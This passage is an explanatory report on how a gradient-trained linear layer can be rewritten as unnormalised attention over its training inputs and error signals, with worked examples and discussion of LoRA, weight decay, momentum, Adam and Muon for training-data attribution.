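# Reading gradient-trained linear layers as attention over their training examples

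## Linear layers, error signals and attention

A linear layer in a neural network multiplies its input by a matrix of adjustable numbers, called weights. Most of a large language model's weights are in linear layers. Training adjusts them by gradient descent, which makes many small corrections, each in the direction that lowers the model's error on a few training examples. Each correction to a linear layer depends in a simple way on the input the layer was processing at the time, so the trained layer can also be described as its initial weights plus attention over all the inputs it received in training. Attention, the central operation of the transformer architecture behind today's language models, compares a query with a set of stored keys and mixes the stored values according to how well each key matches the query.

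Aizerman, Braverman and Rozonoer published the mathematics in 1964 for the perceptron, an early neural network. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, restated it for the weight matrices of modern networks and applied it to the question of whether one can identify the training examples that a network drew on for a given output. For example, the image generator DALL-E can draw a radish walking a dog, presumably without any such picture in its training data. It may have combined pictures of radishes with pictures of people walking dogs. Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2022), in the talk of the same title, asked which training sentences help a language model trained on Wikipedia to predict a new article.

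Research on such questions goes by the name of training-data attribution. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, distinguish contributive attribution, which looks for the data that shaped a model's behaviour, from corroborative attribution, which looks for sources that support an output. An encyclopedia entry can confirm an answer perfectly well without having had any part in producing it. Methods differ on this point too. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a system that retrieves the training passages whose representations most resemble the output, because estimating the effect of removing an example would be intractable at that scale. The resulting scores do not come from the model's own computation. Attention over training inputs also rests on similarity, but there the similarity is a factor in the layer's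 actual arithmetic. (It does not follow that the output would have changed by that amount had the example been missing, which is a separate and harder question.)

### What a linear layer computes

A linear layer takes a vector x, a list of d_in numbers, and returns a vector y of d_out numbers:

y = Wx

W is a matrix with d_out rows and d_in columns. Each output is a weighted sum of the inputs, and the weights for output i are the entries in row i. Many layers also add a constant vector, the bias, which plays no part in what follows.

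The original transformer, introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), uses linear layers in two places. Some produce the queries, keys and values for the attention mechanism. Others make up the feed-forward block, which has two linear layers with a step between them that sets negative numbers to zero. The vectors passed between blocks have 512 entries and those inside the feed-forward block have 2,048, so each feed-forward matrix holds about a million weights.

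Two details matter when tracing a layer back to its training data. The feed-forward block applies the same matrices separately at every position in the text, so a passage of 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) gives the layer 1,000 inputs. Except at the very bottom of the network, these inputs are internal vectors computed by earlier layers rather than raw data. The earlier layers change during training, so the same sentence will usually reach a given layer as a different vector in the second week than in the first.

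### How the error reaches the layer

Training uses a single number, the loss L, to measure how wrong the model is. For a language model, L is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how a small change in that weight would affect L. Backpropagation computes these effects by applying the chain rule of calculus step by step, from the loss back towards the input.

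*An Exercise in Backpropagation*, a Stanford lecture (Nerrise, 2026), starts with the function f = (x + y) · z at x = −2, y = 5 and z = −4. The forward pass gives x + y = 3 and then f = −12. The backward pass starts at the multiplication. Raising the sum by a small amount changes f by −4 times that amount, because z is −4. The addition passes the −4 unchanged to x and y. Each node multiplies the gradient it receives from above by its own local derivative. This requires no other information about the rest of the network, so the method works for networks of any size.

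A linear layer is one such node. It receives from above the derivative of the loss with respect to its output, a vector with one entry per output. This vector is called the output gradient, g_t, where t labels the input the layer was processing. If entry i of g_t is positive, a slightly larger output i would have increased the loss.

### Why the update is an outer product

From here it is a short step to the weights. The weight in row i and column j, W_ij, affects only output i, and it does so by multiplying input j. A small change in W_ij therefore moves output i by x_j times as much, and the loss by g_i x_j times as much:

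∂L/∂W_ij = g_i x_j

Collecting these derivatives for every i and j gives a matrix with an entry for each pair of one output and one input. This is the outer product of the two vectors, written g_t x_tᵀ or g_t ⊗ x_t. Plain gradient descent subtracts it from the weights after multiplying by the learning rate η_t, a small number that sets the size of the step:

W_{t+1} = W_t − η_t g_t x_tᵀ = W_t + e_t x_tᵀ, with e_t = −η_t g_t

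The vector e_t is the error signal. It points in the direction in which the output should have moved.

A small case makes this concrete. Take a layer with three inputs and two outputs. It receives x_t = (1, 2, 0) and returns (1, 2), but the right answer was (3, 1). With half the squared distance to the right answer as the loss, the output gradient is just output minus target, so g_t = (−2, 1). A learning rate of 0.1 gives e_t = (0.2, −0.1). The update is then a multiplication table, with the error signal down the side and the input along the top:

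| | 1 | 2 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.2** | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| **−0.1** | −0.1 | −0.2 | 0 |

The third column is zero because the third input was zero, so the weights in that column had no effect on the output and are not corrected. Both rows are multiples of the input, so the update has rank one. Given the same input again, the layer returns (2, 1.5), halfway to the target.

This update can also change the layer's output for other inputs. For q = (0, 1, 3), multiplying the table by q adds (0.4, −0.2) to the output, which is twice the error signal. The factor of 2 is the dot product of the old input with the new one, 1·0 + 2·1 + 0·3. An input at right angles to x_t, such as (2, −1, 5), has a dot product of zero with x_t, so its output stays the same. The input (−1, 0, 0) has a dot product of −1, so the update subtracts the error signal from its output. One training step thus adds a correction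 to the layer's output for later inputs, in proportion to their dot product with the training input.

Several recent papers describe the update in terms of memory. *VisionHOPE* (2026) treats the input as the write address and the negative gradient as the write signal. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) calls the output gradient a "local surprise signal" and concludes that a linear layer learns by memorising the error of each prediction. The word "error" was literal in the example, because the layer's output was the prediction and had a target, but it is loose for a layer in the middle of a network, which has no target of its own. That layer's g_t is the gradient it receives through backpropagation, and a large entry means only that the final loss was sensitive to that output.

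Training normally handles a batch of examples at once. Nerrise derives the batch gradient as Xᵀ ∂ℓ/∂Y, where each row of X is one input. (The lecture writes vectors as rows, so its matrices are the transposes of the ones here.) This product is a sum of outer products, one per example. If the loss averages over the batch, the averaging factor goes into g_t.

Training therefore computes everything needed for each term, but ordinary training code then discards it. *Traceprop* (Nautiyal, 2026) presents a tool that records the inputs and output gradients of chosen linear layers during training and keeps them in compressed form. This added 2.6% to the training time of a language model with a billion parameters. The record has to be made during training because the finished matrix holds only the sum of the terms.

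### Queries, keys and values

Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025), in *Key-value memory in the brain*, compare keys and values to a book's index entries and the pages they point to. The entries help readers find a subject but don't describe it, while the pages hold the content. Each item in a key-value memory likewise has a key for finding it and a value to be retrieved. Given a query, the memory compares it with every key and returns a weighted sum of the values.

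Transformers normally use softmax attention. Vaswani and colleagues take the dot product of the query with each key and divide it by √d_k, where d_k is the number of entries in each key vector, because the scores would otherwise grow with d_k. They then apply the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, so the resulting weights are positive and add up to one.

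Unnormalised dot attention leaves all of that out. Irie and colleagues define it with the bare dot product as the weight:

output = Σ_t α_t v_t, with α_t = k_t · q

Softmax and unnormalised attention weight values differently. Suppose that three keys have scores of 2, 0 and −1. Softmax turns these into weights of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so a little of the third value is added even though its key points away from the query. In unnormalised attention the scores themselves are the weights, so the second value contributes nothing and the third is subtracted. Adding a key with a high score also reduces all the other weights under softmax, whereas in unnormalised attention each item's contribution doesn't depend on what else is in the memory.

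Gershman and colleagues call softmax a separation operator because it pushes similar memories apart and lets the best match dominate. Unnormalised attention does not do this. A thousand keys with a score of 0.01 count for as much as five keys with a score of 2, at least if their values point the same way. The attention weights may therefore not single out a handful of training examples.

In the worked example above, the old input acted as a key, the error signal as a value and the new input as a query.

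| Symbol | Name | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| x_t | training input (key) | the vector that entered the layer in training, for one example or one token position | (1, 2, 0) |
| g_t | output gradient | the derivative of the loss with respect to the layer's output for x_t | (−2, 1) |
| e_t | error signal (value) | −η_t g_t | (0.2, −0.1) |
| q | test input (query) | the vector that enters the same layer when the trained model is in use | (0, 1, 3) |
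| α_t | attention weight | x_t · q, which can be negative | 2 |

The keys here are the inputs the layer received during training, unchanged, and any linear layer has them, even in a network without an attention mechanism. These keys and queries are different from the ones in a transformer's own attention mechanism, which attends back over the current text and computes its queries, keys and values with learned matrices.

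The older literature calls this comparison a kernel, a function that scores the similarity of two inputs as a dot product of their features. The attention weight x_t · q is the simplest kernel, in which the features are the entries of the vectors themselves.

The link between outer products and attention also lets us read attention over a prompt as an implicit change of weights. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, dropped the softmax from a transformer's attention and showed that attending to worked examples in the prompt then amounts to adding a sum of outer products to a weight matrix. They interpreted prompting as a kind of implicit fine-tuning, and found similarities between the two in GPT models of 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens* (2023) points out that models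 in practical use keep the softmax. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, show without this approximation that, for a given token, the effect of the prompt equals a rank-one change to the first matrix of the feed-forward block. Their analysis covers only the last token and the first block, a restriction that *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) addresses. Dherin and colleagues add that the hardware never performs this update, and that any series of additive changes to a matrix can be written as gradient descent on some loss. In a trained layer, gradient descent did add each outer product, and attention over the training examples is a mathematical description of the result. Tracing trained weights back to their training examples calls for this second reading.

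### Fine-tuning and LoRA

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a much smaller and more specific dataset. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) defines full fine-tuning as training that starts from the pretrained weights and updates all of them. This helps with attribution because the pretrained weights can serve as the initial weights W₀. Attribution then only has to account for the training inputs of the fine-tuning run, perhaps thousands of documents instead of a large part of the internet.

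LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is the cheaper alternative that Hu and colleagues introduced. It freezes W₀ and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

h = W₀x + BAx

In GPT-3 the vectors have 12,288 entries, so a square weight matrix holds about 151 million numbers. With a rank of 4, B and A together hold fewer than 100,000. B starts at zero, so the model's behaviour is unchanged when fine-tuning begins.

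*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, found that LoRA learns as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized instruction and reasoning datasets, provided that the adapters cover all layers and not only the attention matrices. It falls behind once the dataset exceeds the adapter's capacity. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) compared the weights instead of the scores and found that the two methods produce matrices with very different structure. The update rule alone should produce some difference, because gradient descent under LoRA updates A and B separately and never adds e_t x_tᵀ to the full matrix. An adapter therefore needs its own dual form.

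## How a trained layer becomes attention over its training inputs

The dual form is easiest to see in the perceptron, a classifier from the 1950s with a single output. It has one weight vector w, which starts at zero, and it puts an input x into class +1 or class −1 according to the sign of w · x. Training goes through the examples one at a time. A correct answer leaves the weights alone. After a mistake, the learning rule adds the example to the weights if its label y_i is +1 and subtracts it if the label is −1:

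w ← w + y_i x_i

Nothing else ever changes w, so at any point in training it is a sum of misclassified examples:

w = Σ_i c_i y_i x_i

Here c_i counts the mistakes on example i. Suppose P = (2, 1) has label +1, N = (1, 2) has label −1, and a score of zero means class −1. The initial zero vector misclassifies P, so w becomes (2, 1). N then scores 4, which puts it in the wrong class, so w becomes (2, 1) − (1, 2) = (1, −1). This w classifies both examples correctly. A new input q = (3, 1) scores w · q = 2. Comparing q with the two misclassified examples gives the same score, P · q − N · q = 7 − 5 = 2.

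A program can therefore store a mistake count for each example instead of w. The examples then enter only through dot products, and replacing the dot product with another kernel gives the kernel perceptron, a classifier with curved boundaries. Aizerman, Braverman and Rozonoèr (1964), in *Theoretical foundation of potential functions method in pattern recognition*, arrived at this in the opposite order. They began with a method that adds up "potential functions", proved that it converges in a finite number of steps under a hypothesis about how the classes are separated, and then showed that the perceptron is one way of carrying it out.

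### From a weight vector to a matrix

A linear layer in a modern network has many outputs, and its error signal is graded rather than simply right or wrong. Under a smooth loss, nearly every training example therefore adds at least a small term to the sum, whereas an example that the perceptron always classified correctly adds nothing to w.

Irie and colleagues carried the argument over to matrices. Write W_t for the matrix after the t-th update. The first two updates give

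W_1 = W₀ + e_1 x_1ᵀ

W_2 = W_1 + e_2 x_2ᵀ = W₀ + e_1 x_1ᵀ + e_2 x_2ᵀ

and by step T the matrix is

W_T = W₀ + Σ_t e_t x_tᵀ

Now multiply by a test input q. Multiplication distributes over the sum:

W_T q = W₀q + Σ_t (e_t x_tᵀ) q

Matrix multiplication is associative, so the brackets can move:

W_T q = W₀q + Σ_t e_t (x_tᵀ q)

The bracket is now a single number, the dot product of x_t and q, and it can go in front:

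W_T q = W₀q + Σ_t (x_t · q) e_t = W₀q + Σ_t α_t e_t

The sum on the right is unnormalised dot attention, with the training inputs as keys, the error signals as values and the test input as the query. W₀q is the untrained layer's output for q. The primal and dual forms differ only in where the brackets go. The primal form adds up the outer products and then applies the total to q, while the dual form compares q with each training input and then adds up the results.

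The proof requires only that the updates be outer products. It makes no assumption about the loss, the depth of the network or what lies above and below the layer. Irie and colleagues state the underlying proposition for any two lists of vectors, and gradient descent only supplies the lists. Finding the values still requires running the training, because each error signal depends on the weights at that moment, and so on every earlier update.

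### Batches and token positions

Since a batch update is itself a sum of outer products, the derivation goes through unchanged if t counts individual inputs instead of updates. T is then the batch size times the number of updates, so 3,000 updates with batches of 128 give 384,000 key-value pairs. An example that comes round again on a later pass through the data takes up a new slot, with a new error signal and usually a new key.

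In a language model, each token position fills its own slot. In *Backward Lens*, Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024) write the gradient for a prompt of n tokens as a sum of n outer products, which limits its rank to n. They tested this on GPT-2 and Llama2-7B by computing the gradients for 100 single-fact edits. For the first feed-forward matrix, the rank equalled the number of tokens more than 98.5% of the time in every layer except the last, where it was one. The last layer differed because the loss depended only on the prediction after the final token, and no other position in the top feed-forward block can affect that prediction. Ordinary training scores the prediction at every position, so the top block gets error signals from all of them.

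Katz and colleagues found that the error signals at most positions were close to zero, so most of these slots matter little, at least in a single edit. In GPT2-xl, the large error signals were at the tokens naming the subject in the early layers, and at the last token of the prompt around the second quarter of the layers.

A position's error signal can reflect later predictions as well as its own next-token prediction. Later tokens attend back to that position, so its gradient includes its effect on their losses. A high attention weight picks out a token in a particular context, but the correction stored there may therefore concern a word several places later.

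### Two training steps by hand

Take a layer with two inputs and one output, initial weights W₀ = (0, 0), loss ½(ŷ − y)² and a learning rate of 0.5. Here ŷ is the layer's output and y the target, so the error signal is 0.5 times (y − ŷ). Training uses example A and then example B:

| Example | Input (key) | Target | Output before the update | Error signal (value) | Weights after the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
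| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | (0.5, 0) |
| B | (1, 1) | 0 | 0.5 | −0.25 | (0.25, −0.25) |

For the test input q = (2, 1), the primal form gives 2 · 0.25 − 1 · 0.25 = 0.25. In the dual form, W₀q is zero and the two examples supply everything:

| Example | Attention weight | Error signal | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| B | 3 | −0.25 | −0.75 |
| Total | | | 0.25 |

B matches the query better than A does, but it lowers the output by less than A raises it. Ranking by attention weight alone would put B first, but the direction and size of its effect on the sum also depend on the error signals.

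B's target was 0, but its stored value is −0.25 because the layer was already returning 0.5 for that input. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) contrasts this with a simpler kind of memory, dating back to Teuvo Kohonen's work in 1972, which stores the desired value itself. Such a memory works perfectly with one stored pair. If the outer product of a value v and the key (0, 1, 0) is added to an empty matrix, the same key returns v. The memory fails with A and B, because writing the targets 1 and 0 under their keys gives the weights (1, 0), which return 1 for B instead of 0. The delta rule writes only the difference between the target and what the memory currently returns, which is equivalent to gradient descent on a squared error. So the values in a trained layer are corrections to its outputs at the time, rather than the desired outputs themselves.

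For the same reason, the values depend on the order of training. Irie and colleagues point out that shuffling the stored pairs leaves the sum unchanged. But training on B first changes the values. The untrained layer already gives the right answer for B, 0, so B's error signal is zero. A then gets 0.5 as before, the weights end at (0.5, 0), and the output for q is 1 instead of 0.25.

### What later training does to earlier terms

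Plain gradient descent only adds terms to the sum. Irie and colleagues conclude that nothing is "forgotten" in the dual form, and that the limit on the layer's memory is retrieval. This is right in the sense that removing every term added after step t, in every layer, restores the network to exactly what it was at step t, including any abilities it has since lost. If a network learns to recognise digits and then gets worse at it while learning to recognise clothes, the terms from the digits are still in the sum, but the terms from the clothes interfere with them.

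Gershman and colleagues make the stronger claim that linear layers retain information about all their training inputs, although access to it may be lost for a time. That is true of the list of keys and values but not of the matrix. Training on A gave the weights (0.5, 0). Suppose it continues with the same input and a target of −0.5. The output is 0.5, the error signal is −0.5, and the weights return to (0, 0). The list now has two entries that cancel for every possible query. The matrix is identical to one that has had no training, so no retrieval method could recover A from it.

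This was bound to happen, because the list grows by d_in + d_out numbers with each training input while the matrix stays the same size. *Retrieval-Centric Deep Learning in Growing Nonparametric Neural Networks* (Schlegel, Nasser and colleagues, including Irie, 2026) describes ordinary training as "possibly irreversible compression". The networks it introduces store a key and a value for each training input, and it suggests that an algorithm might one day revive old memories in them. It loosely compares this to the "silent memory" of neurobiology, in which artificially stimulating neurons brings back a memory that seemed lost. The comparison applies to an ordinary network only if someone has kept the list.

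### Inputs unlike anything in training

If a test input is orthogonal to every training input, all its attention weights are zero, and the layer returns W₀q, the same output it would have given before training. Exact orthogonality is rare. The keys of A and B already span the plane, so only the zero vector is orthogonal to both. In a layer with 4,096 inputs, the same is true once there are 4,096 linearly independent keys, and a few long documents can supply that many token positions.

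An input q is the sum of some combination of the training inputs and a remainder at right angles to all of them. Training changes only the layer's response to the first part, and the initial weights alone determine its response to the remainder. After training on A alone, for example, q = (2, 1) splits into (2, 0) and (0, 1), and the whole learned response comes from (2, 0). For a short fine-tuning run, this limits which inputs a layer's new weights can affect.

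The signs of the attention weights also vary from layer to layer. If the step before a layer sets negative numbers to zero, as in the original transformer's feed-forward block, the layer's inputs are all non-negative, and so are its attention weights. Any negative contribution that a training example makes to the layer's output must then come from the error signals.

### Why the weights alone do not reveal the training inputs

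The final weights in the worked example, (0.25, −0.25), equal 0.25 times (1, −1). A memory with the single key (1, −1) and the value 0.25 therefore gives the same output as the trained layer for every query, although (1, −1) was never a training input. Starting from zero, a single step on (1, −1) with a target of 0.5 and the same learning rate would also produce exactly these weights. Two different training histories can therefore end in the same matrix, and we can't tell from the matrix alone which one produced it.

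Irie and colleagues note that a matrix can be written as attention in more than one way, and that standard decompositions give more compact forms. A matrix never needs more key-value pairs than the smaller of its two dimensions, however long the training was. The decomposition into training inputs is far larger, and its one advantage is connecting the layer's output to actual training data. But it requires a record of the training run, so they couldn't apply their analysis to models that others had already trained.

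Having the training data but not the error signals doesn't solve this. If we add a third key, C = (0, 1), to the example, then B = A + C. We can then raise B's value by any amount and lower the values of A and C by the same amount without changing the matrix. The same freedom exists whenever a layer has had more training inputs than it has input dimensions, which is nearly always, so infinitely many sets of values fit the same keys and final weights.

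### Two rounds of retrieval in self-attention

The linear layers that compute a transformer's queries, keys and values each have a dual form too. Irie and colleagues describe the result as a hierarchy in which the projections retrieve from the training data and softmax attention then retrieves from the current context. Behrouz and colleagues similarly describe a version without softmax as one memory nested inside another.

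The values show how the two rounds fit together. Let h_j be the vector at position j of the context, W_V the matrix that turns it into a value, and a_j the softmax weight on that position. One attention head then returns

Σ_j a_j W_V h_j = W_V h̄, with h̄ = Σ_j a_j h_j

Substituting the dual form for W_V gives W_V,0 h̄ + Σ_t (x_t · h̄) e_t, where W_V,0 is the initial matrix. The query to the training data is h̄, the average of the context vectors weighted by softmax attention. Given those softmax weights, the output still splits exactly into one contribution per training input.

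The softmax weights themselves don't split up in this way. The score between positions i and j is the dot product of W_Q h_i and W_K h_j, and both matrices have changed in training. Multiplying out their dual forms produces a term for every pair of training inputs, one from each matrix:

(x_s · h_i)(x_t · h_j)(e_s · e_t)

Here e_s comes from the query matrix and e_t from the key matrix. There are also mixed terms with the initial weights, and the softmax makes each score's effect depend on all the others. The training inputs therefore jointly determine where the head attends, and this can't be split into a sum of separate contributions from each input. Irie and colleagues describe a second retrieval among the items "selected" by the first, but "selected" is imprecise because the first retrieval is unnormalised and includes every training input not orthogonal to the query.

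### Stored keys and the final query

The identity is exact for each linear layer taken by itself, apart from rounding errors. Schlegel and colleagues contrast it with Pedro Domingos's description of a whole network as a kernel machine, which is an approximation. The formula for one layer takes the query vector q as given, so it doesn't show how q depends on the training data through the layers below, which learned from the same examples.

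A related problem is that the lower layers change during training. For any layer above the first, the lower layers compute each key with their weights at step t, but compute the query with their final weights. The attention weight thus compares an old representation of the training text with a new representation of the test text.

*Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (2026) gives an exact way to separate the two kinds of change. Suppose a text enters a layer as x at one time and as x′ later, while the weights go from W to W′. Then

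W′x′ − Wx = (W′ − W) x + W′ (x′ − x)

The first term on the right is the effect of the new weights on the old key. The second is key drift, which affects a layer whenever anything below it changes, even if the layer's own weights stay fixed.

Suppose, for example, that the lower layers mapped A to (1, 0) in training but map it to (0.8, 0.6) afterwards. The layer returned 0.5 for A right after the update on A. The finished layer returns 0.25 · 0.8 − 0.25 · 0.6 = 0.05. The output has fallen by 0.45, of which the update on B accounts for 0.25 and key drift for 0.20.

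If the training data were run through the final model and the resulting vectors used as keys, the keys would reflect how the finished model represents the data. The similarities would also be easier to interpret, since one model would have produced both the keys and the query. But the sum would no longer equal the layer's output. With A's key replaced by (0.8, 0.6) and B's unchanged, the total for q = (2, 1) is 0.35, while the layer returns 0.25.

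How much this matters depends on the layer and the kind of training. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) compared a language model's internal vectors before and after fine-tuning by reinforcement learning. Their cosine similarity (1 means the same direction) was about 0.99 at layer 1 and 0.49 at layer 28. For pretraining, *Layer by Layer* (2025) tracked the Pythia models across checkpoints and found that the earliest layers changed very little after an initial phase, while the middle layers changed most. It used summary measures such as entropy instead of comparing vectors directly, so the two patterns need not conflict. Both suggest that attention weights are easier to interpret directly in the earliest layers. Fine-tuning also helps because drift starts only from the pretrained model, so the earliest keys in the record are the base model's own vectors.

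### A different key-value reading of the feed-forward block

Another line of research also describes parts of a transformer as key-value memory, but with different keys. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) treat each row of a feed-forward block's first matrix as a key. The block compares its input with every key. The match scores, with negative ones set to zero, are the weights on value vectors stored in the second matrix.

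"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" studied a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 keys per layer, and sampled 160 keys. For each key, the researchers ran the trained model over every sentence opening in the training set and collected the 25 that activated the key most. Graduate students found at least one recurring pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. In the lower layers, these patterns were mostly superficial, such as texts ending in the word "substitutes". In the higher layers, a key might respond to passages about television shows.

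| | Dual form of a linear layer | Feed-forward block as memory |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | any one linear layer | two matrices and the step between them |
| Keys | inputs recorded in training | rows of the first weight matrix |
| Values | error signals | vectors in the second weight matrix |
| Number of pairs | grows with training | fixed, 4,096 per layer in this model |
| Link to training text | built in | found afterwards by running the final model |

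Geva and colleagues' method finds the training texts that most strongly activate a key in the finished model. Those texts may have contributed little to forming the key, since the model can respond strongly to a sentence that produced almost no error signal in training. However, the method needs no record of the training run and works on any model with open weights and available training data.

Treating feed-forward layers as key-value memories has worked fairly well as a way of finding interpretable features. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to break a model's activations into interpretable parts. On a test of whether features detect known concepts in Llama-3.1-8B, the model's own feed-forward keys scored 0.876 and the autoencoder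 scored 0.879. However, a transformer with random weights scored 0.837, so most of that score doesn't depend on anything the model learned.

The dual form shows what Geva and colleagues' keys are made of. Row j of the first matrix is

w_j = w_j,0 + Σ_t e_t[j] x_t

where w_j,0 is the initial row and e_t[j] is entry j of the error signal. Each of their keys is thus its starting value plus a weighted sum of the inputs the layer received in training. Katz and colleagues call this the "imprint": a training step adds copies of the layer's inputs to some rows and subtracts them from others. The second matrix undergoes a "shift" towards the token that the model should have predicted. At the top of the network, the error signal is a weighted sum of token embeddings (the vectors that stand for the tokens in the vocabulary), with a positive weight on the correct token and negative weights on all the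 others. The connections that bypass each block carry the same vector down to the lower layers, where it becomes part of their error signals too.

To test this, Katz and colleagues skipped the backward pass and edited facts in GPT2-xl by adding a single outer product to one feed-forward matrix, with the last token's input as the key and the embedding of the desired answer as the value. On the edited prompts this did about as well as established editing methods, but it generalised less well to paraphrases than one of them, ROME. So for a single fact, the value that gradient descent would add is close to the embedding of the answer. They worked with plain gradient descent and one prompt at a time, and they note that optimizers such as Adam rescale the gradient and change its rank.

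## How optimizers, adapters and other attention rules change the formula

Plain gradient descent adds one outer product per training input and doesn't change it afterwards. Irie and colleagues trained their image classifiers this way, so the formula applies to them unchanged. Developers of language models mostly add weight decay and momentum, usually as part of the optimizer Adam or, more recently, Muon, and they often fine-tune LoRA adapters instead of full matrices. The trained layer is still a sum over its training inputs with all of these methods, but the terms are different.

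### Weight decay and momentum

Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction γ at each step, to stop the weights from growing too large:

W_t = (1 − γ) W_{t−1} + e_t x_tᵀ

Each step shrinks the whole matrix, including every outer product already in it. After T steps the result is

W_T = (1 − γ)^T W₀ + Σ_t (1 − γ)^{T−t} e_t x_tᵀ

Schlegel and colleagues derive this for networks that store their keys and values explicitly. In these networks, weight decay scales down every stored value at every step. In the two-step example with A and B, a decay of γ = 0.1 would reduce A's value from 0.5 to 0.45 during the second step. The output for q = (2, 1) would then be 0.15 instead of 0.25.

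Irie and colleagues' remark that nothing is "forgotten" therefore needs qualifying, because old terms stay in the sum but fade. How far they fade depends mainly on the length of training. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay setting of 0.1, both fairly typical, γ is 0.00001. The first training input then keeps 97% of its weight through a fine-tuning run of 3,000 steps, but only 5% through a pretraining run of 300,000. Schlegel and colleagues suggest deleting a stored pair once its value falls below a threshold, which would limit the size of the memory.

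In full fine-tuning, W₀ is the pretrained matrix, so weight decay shrinks it too. A small part of the difference between the fine-tuned layer and the original comes from this decay and can't be attributed to any training example.

Schlegel and colleagues also tested a more selective kind of decay, which shrinks the matrix only along the direction of the current input. In the dual form, this subtracts λ(x_s · x_t) x_t from each old key x_s, where λ sets the strength of the decay. Terms whose keys resemble the current input fade, and the others stay as they were. On the CIFAR-10 image classification benchmark, this raised the test accuracy of a ten-layer network from 67% to 74%, while ordinary weight decay helped only slightly.

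Momentum carries part of each update over into the steps that follow. The optimizer keeps a running total V and adds the total to the weights:

V_t = μV_{t−1} + e_t x_tᵀ

W_t = W_{t−1} + V_t

The outer product from step t therefore enters the weights once at full size, then again at μ times that size, then at μ², and so on. By step T its total coefficient is

1 + μ + μ² + … + μ^{T−t} = (1 − μ^{T−t+1}) / (1 − μ)

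With the common setting μ = 0.9, this coefficient approaches 10 for old examples. It is only 1 for the last training input and 6.5 for the tenth from last, because training stopped before their error signals had taken full effect. Momentum therefore discounts the newest examples, unlike weight decay, which discounts the oldest. If the learning rate varies, each repetition of an error signal uses the rate of the step that applies it, and the value becomes −g_t Σ_s η_s μ^{s−t}, with s running from t to the end of training.

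Both rules change only the values, multiplying each one by a factor that depends on the example's age. The attention weight is still the plain dot product of x_t and q.

### Adam

Adam combines momentum with a separate step size for every weight. It keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient and divides that weight's update by the square root of the average. A weight whose gradients have been small therefore moves further than it would under plain gradient descent.

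Leave momentum aside for a moment, and let D_ij be one over the divisor for the weight in row i and column j. The update to that weight is D_ij e_t[i] x_t[j]. Multiplying the updated row by q adds the following to output i:

e_t[i] Σ_j D_ij x_t[j] q[j]

The error signal is still the value. But the attention weight is now Σ_j D_ij x_t[j] q[j], and it differs from one output to the next because each row of weights has its own divisors. (This per-layer form is the report's own derivation.)

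In the earlier example, the training input is (1, 2, 0), the error signal is (0.2, −0.1) and the learning rate is 0.1. On Adam's first step, the running averages contain only the current gradient, so Adam divides each gradient by its size. Every weight with a nonzero gradient then moves by 0.1, the learning rate. For the test input (0, 1, 3), this changes the outputs by 0.1 and −0.1, whereas plain gradient descent would change them by 0.4 and −0.2. The training input therefore has an attention weight of 0.5 for the first output and 1 for the second, instead of the single weight of 2 it has under gradient descent.

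Under plain gradient descent, a training input has no effect on test inputs at right angles to it, but Adam removes this guarantee. For example, the dot product of (1, 1) and (1, −1) is zero, but if D scales the first column by 1 and the second by 0.1, the attention weight is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. With Adam, a training input is sure to have no effect on a test input only if no coordinate is nonzero in both.

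The divisors also depend on the training data. An example with large gradients in some column raises the divisors there, which lowers the attention weights of other examples that rely on the same column. The example's own contribution doesn't include this effect. The divisors can't be split neatly between examples, because Adam squares the gradient of the whole batch, and the square contains products of different examples' gradients. The contributions still add up exactly to the layer's output, but only if we treat the divisors as fixed.

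With momentum restored, each error signal takes effect over many steps, each with its own divisors, so D_ij becomes a weighted sum of the scaling factors from step t onwards. *ExPLAIND* (Eichin, Du and colleagues, 2026) also takes the divisors as given when decomposing the output of a whole network trained with AdamW, the version of Adam with weight decay.

Storing the divisors would take a lot of space. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 17 million of them at every step, compared with 8,192 numbers for the key and value of one training input. But the keys and output gradients determine every batch gradient, and the batch gradients determine the divisors. A complete record of the keys and output gradients is therefore enough to recompute the divisors, as long as it includes any factor by which the training code scaled down unusually large gradients.

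### Muon

Muon treats the update as a matrix instead of a collection of separate weights. *Gram Newton-Schulz*, a post about making Muon faster, calls it the emerging optimizer of choice for leading language models and gives Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-5 as examples. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines the update in terms of M, the gradient with momentum. Like any matrix, M can be written as a sum of outer products of perpendicular unit vectors, each multiplied by a positive number called a singular value. Muon replaces each singular value with 1, multiplies the resulting matrix by the learning rate, and subtracts it from the weights.

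The new matrix is (MMᵀ)^{−1/2} M. Since M is a sum of outer products g_s x_sᵀ, the matrix in front can go inside the sum and multiply each g_s. On this reading, Muon transforms the values g_s and leaves the keys x_s unchanged. Wang and colleagues write the same matrix as M(MᵀM)^{−1/2}, which applies the extra factor to the keys instead.

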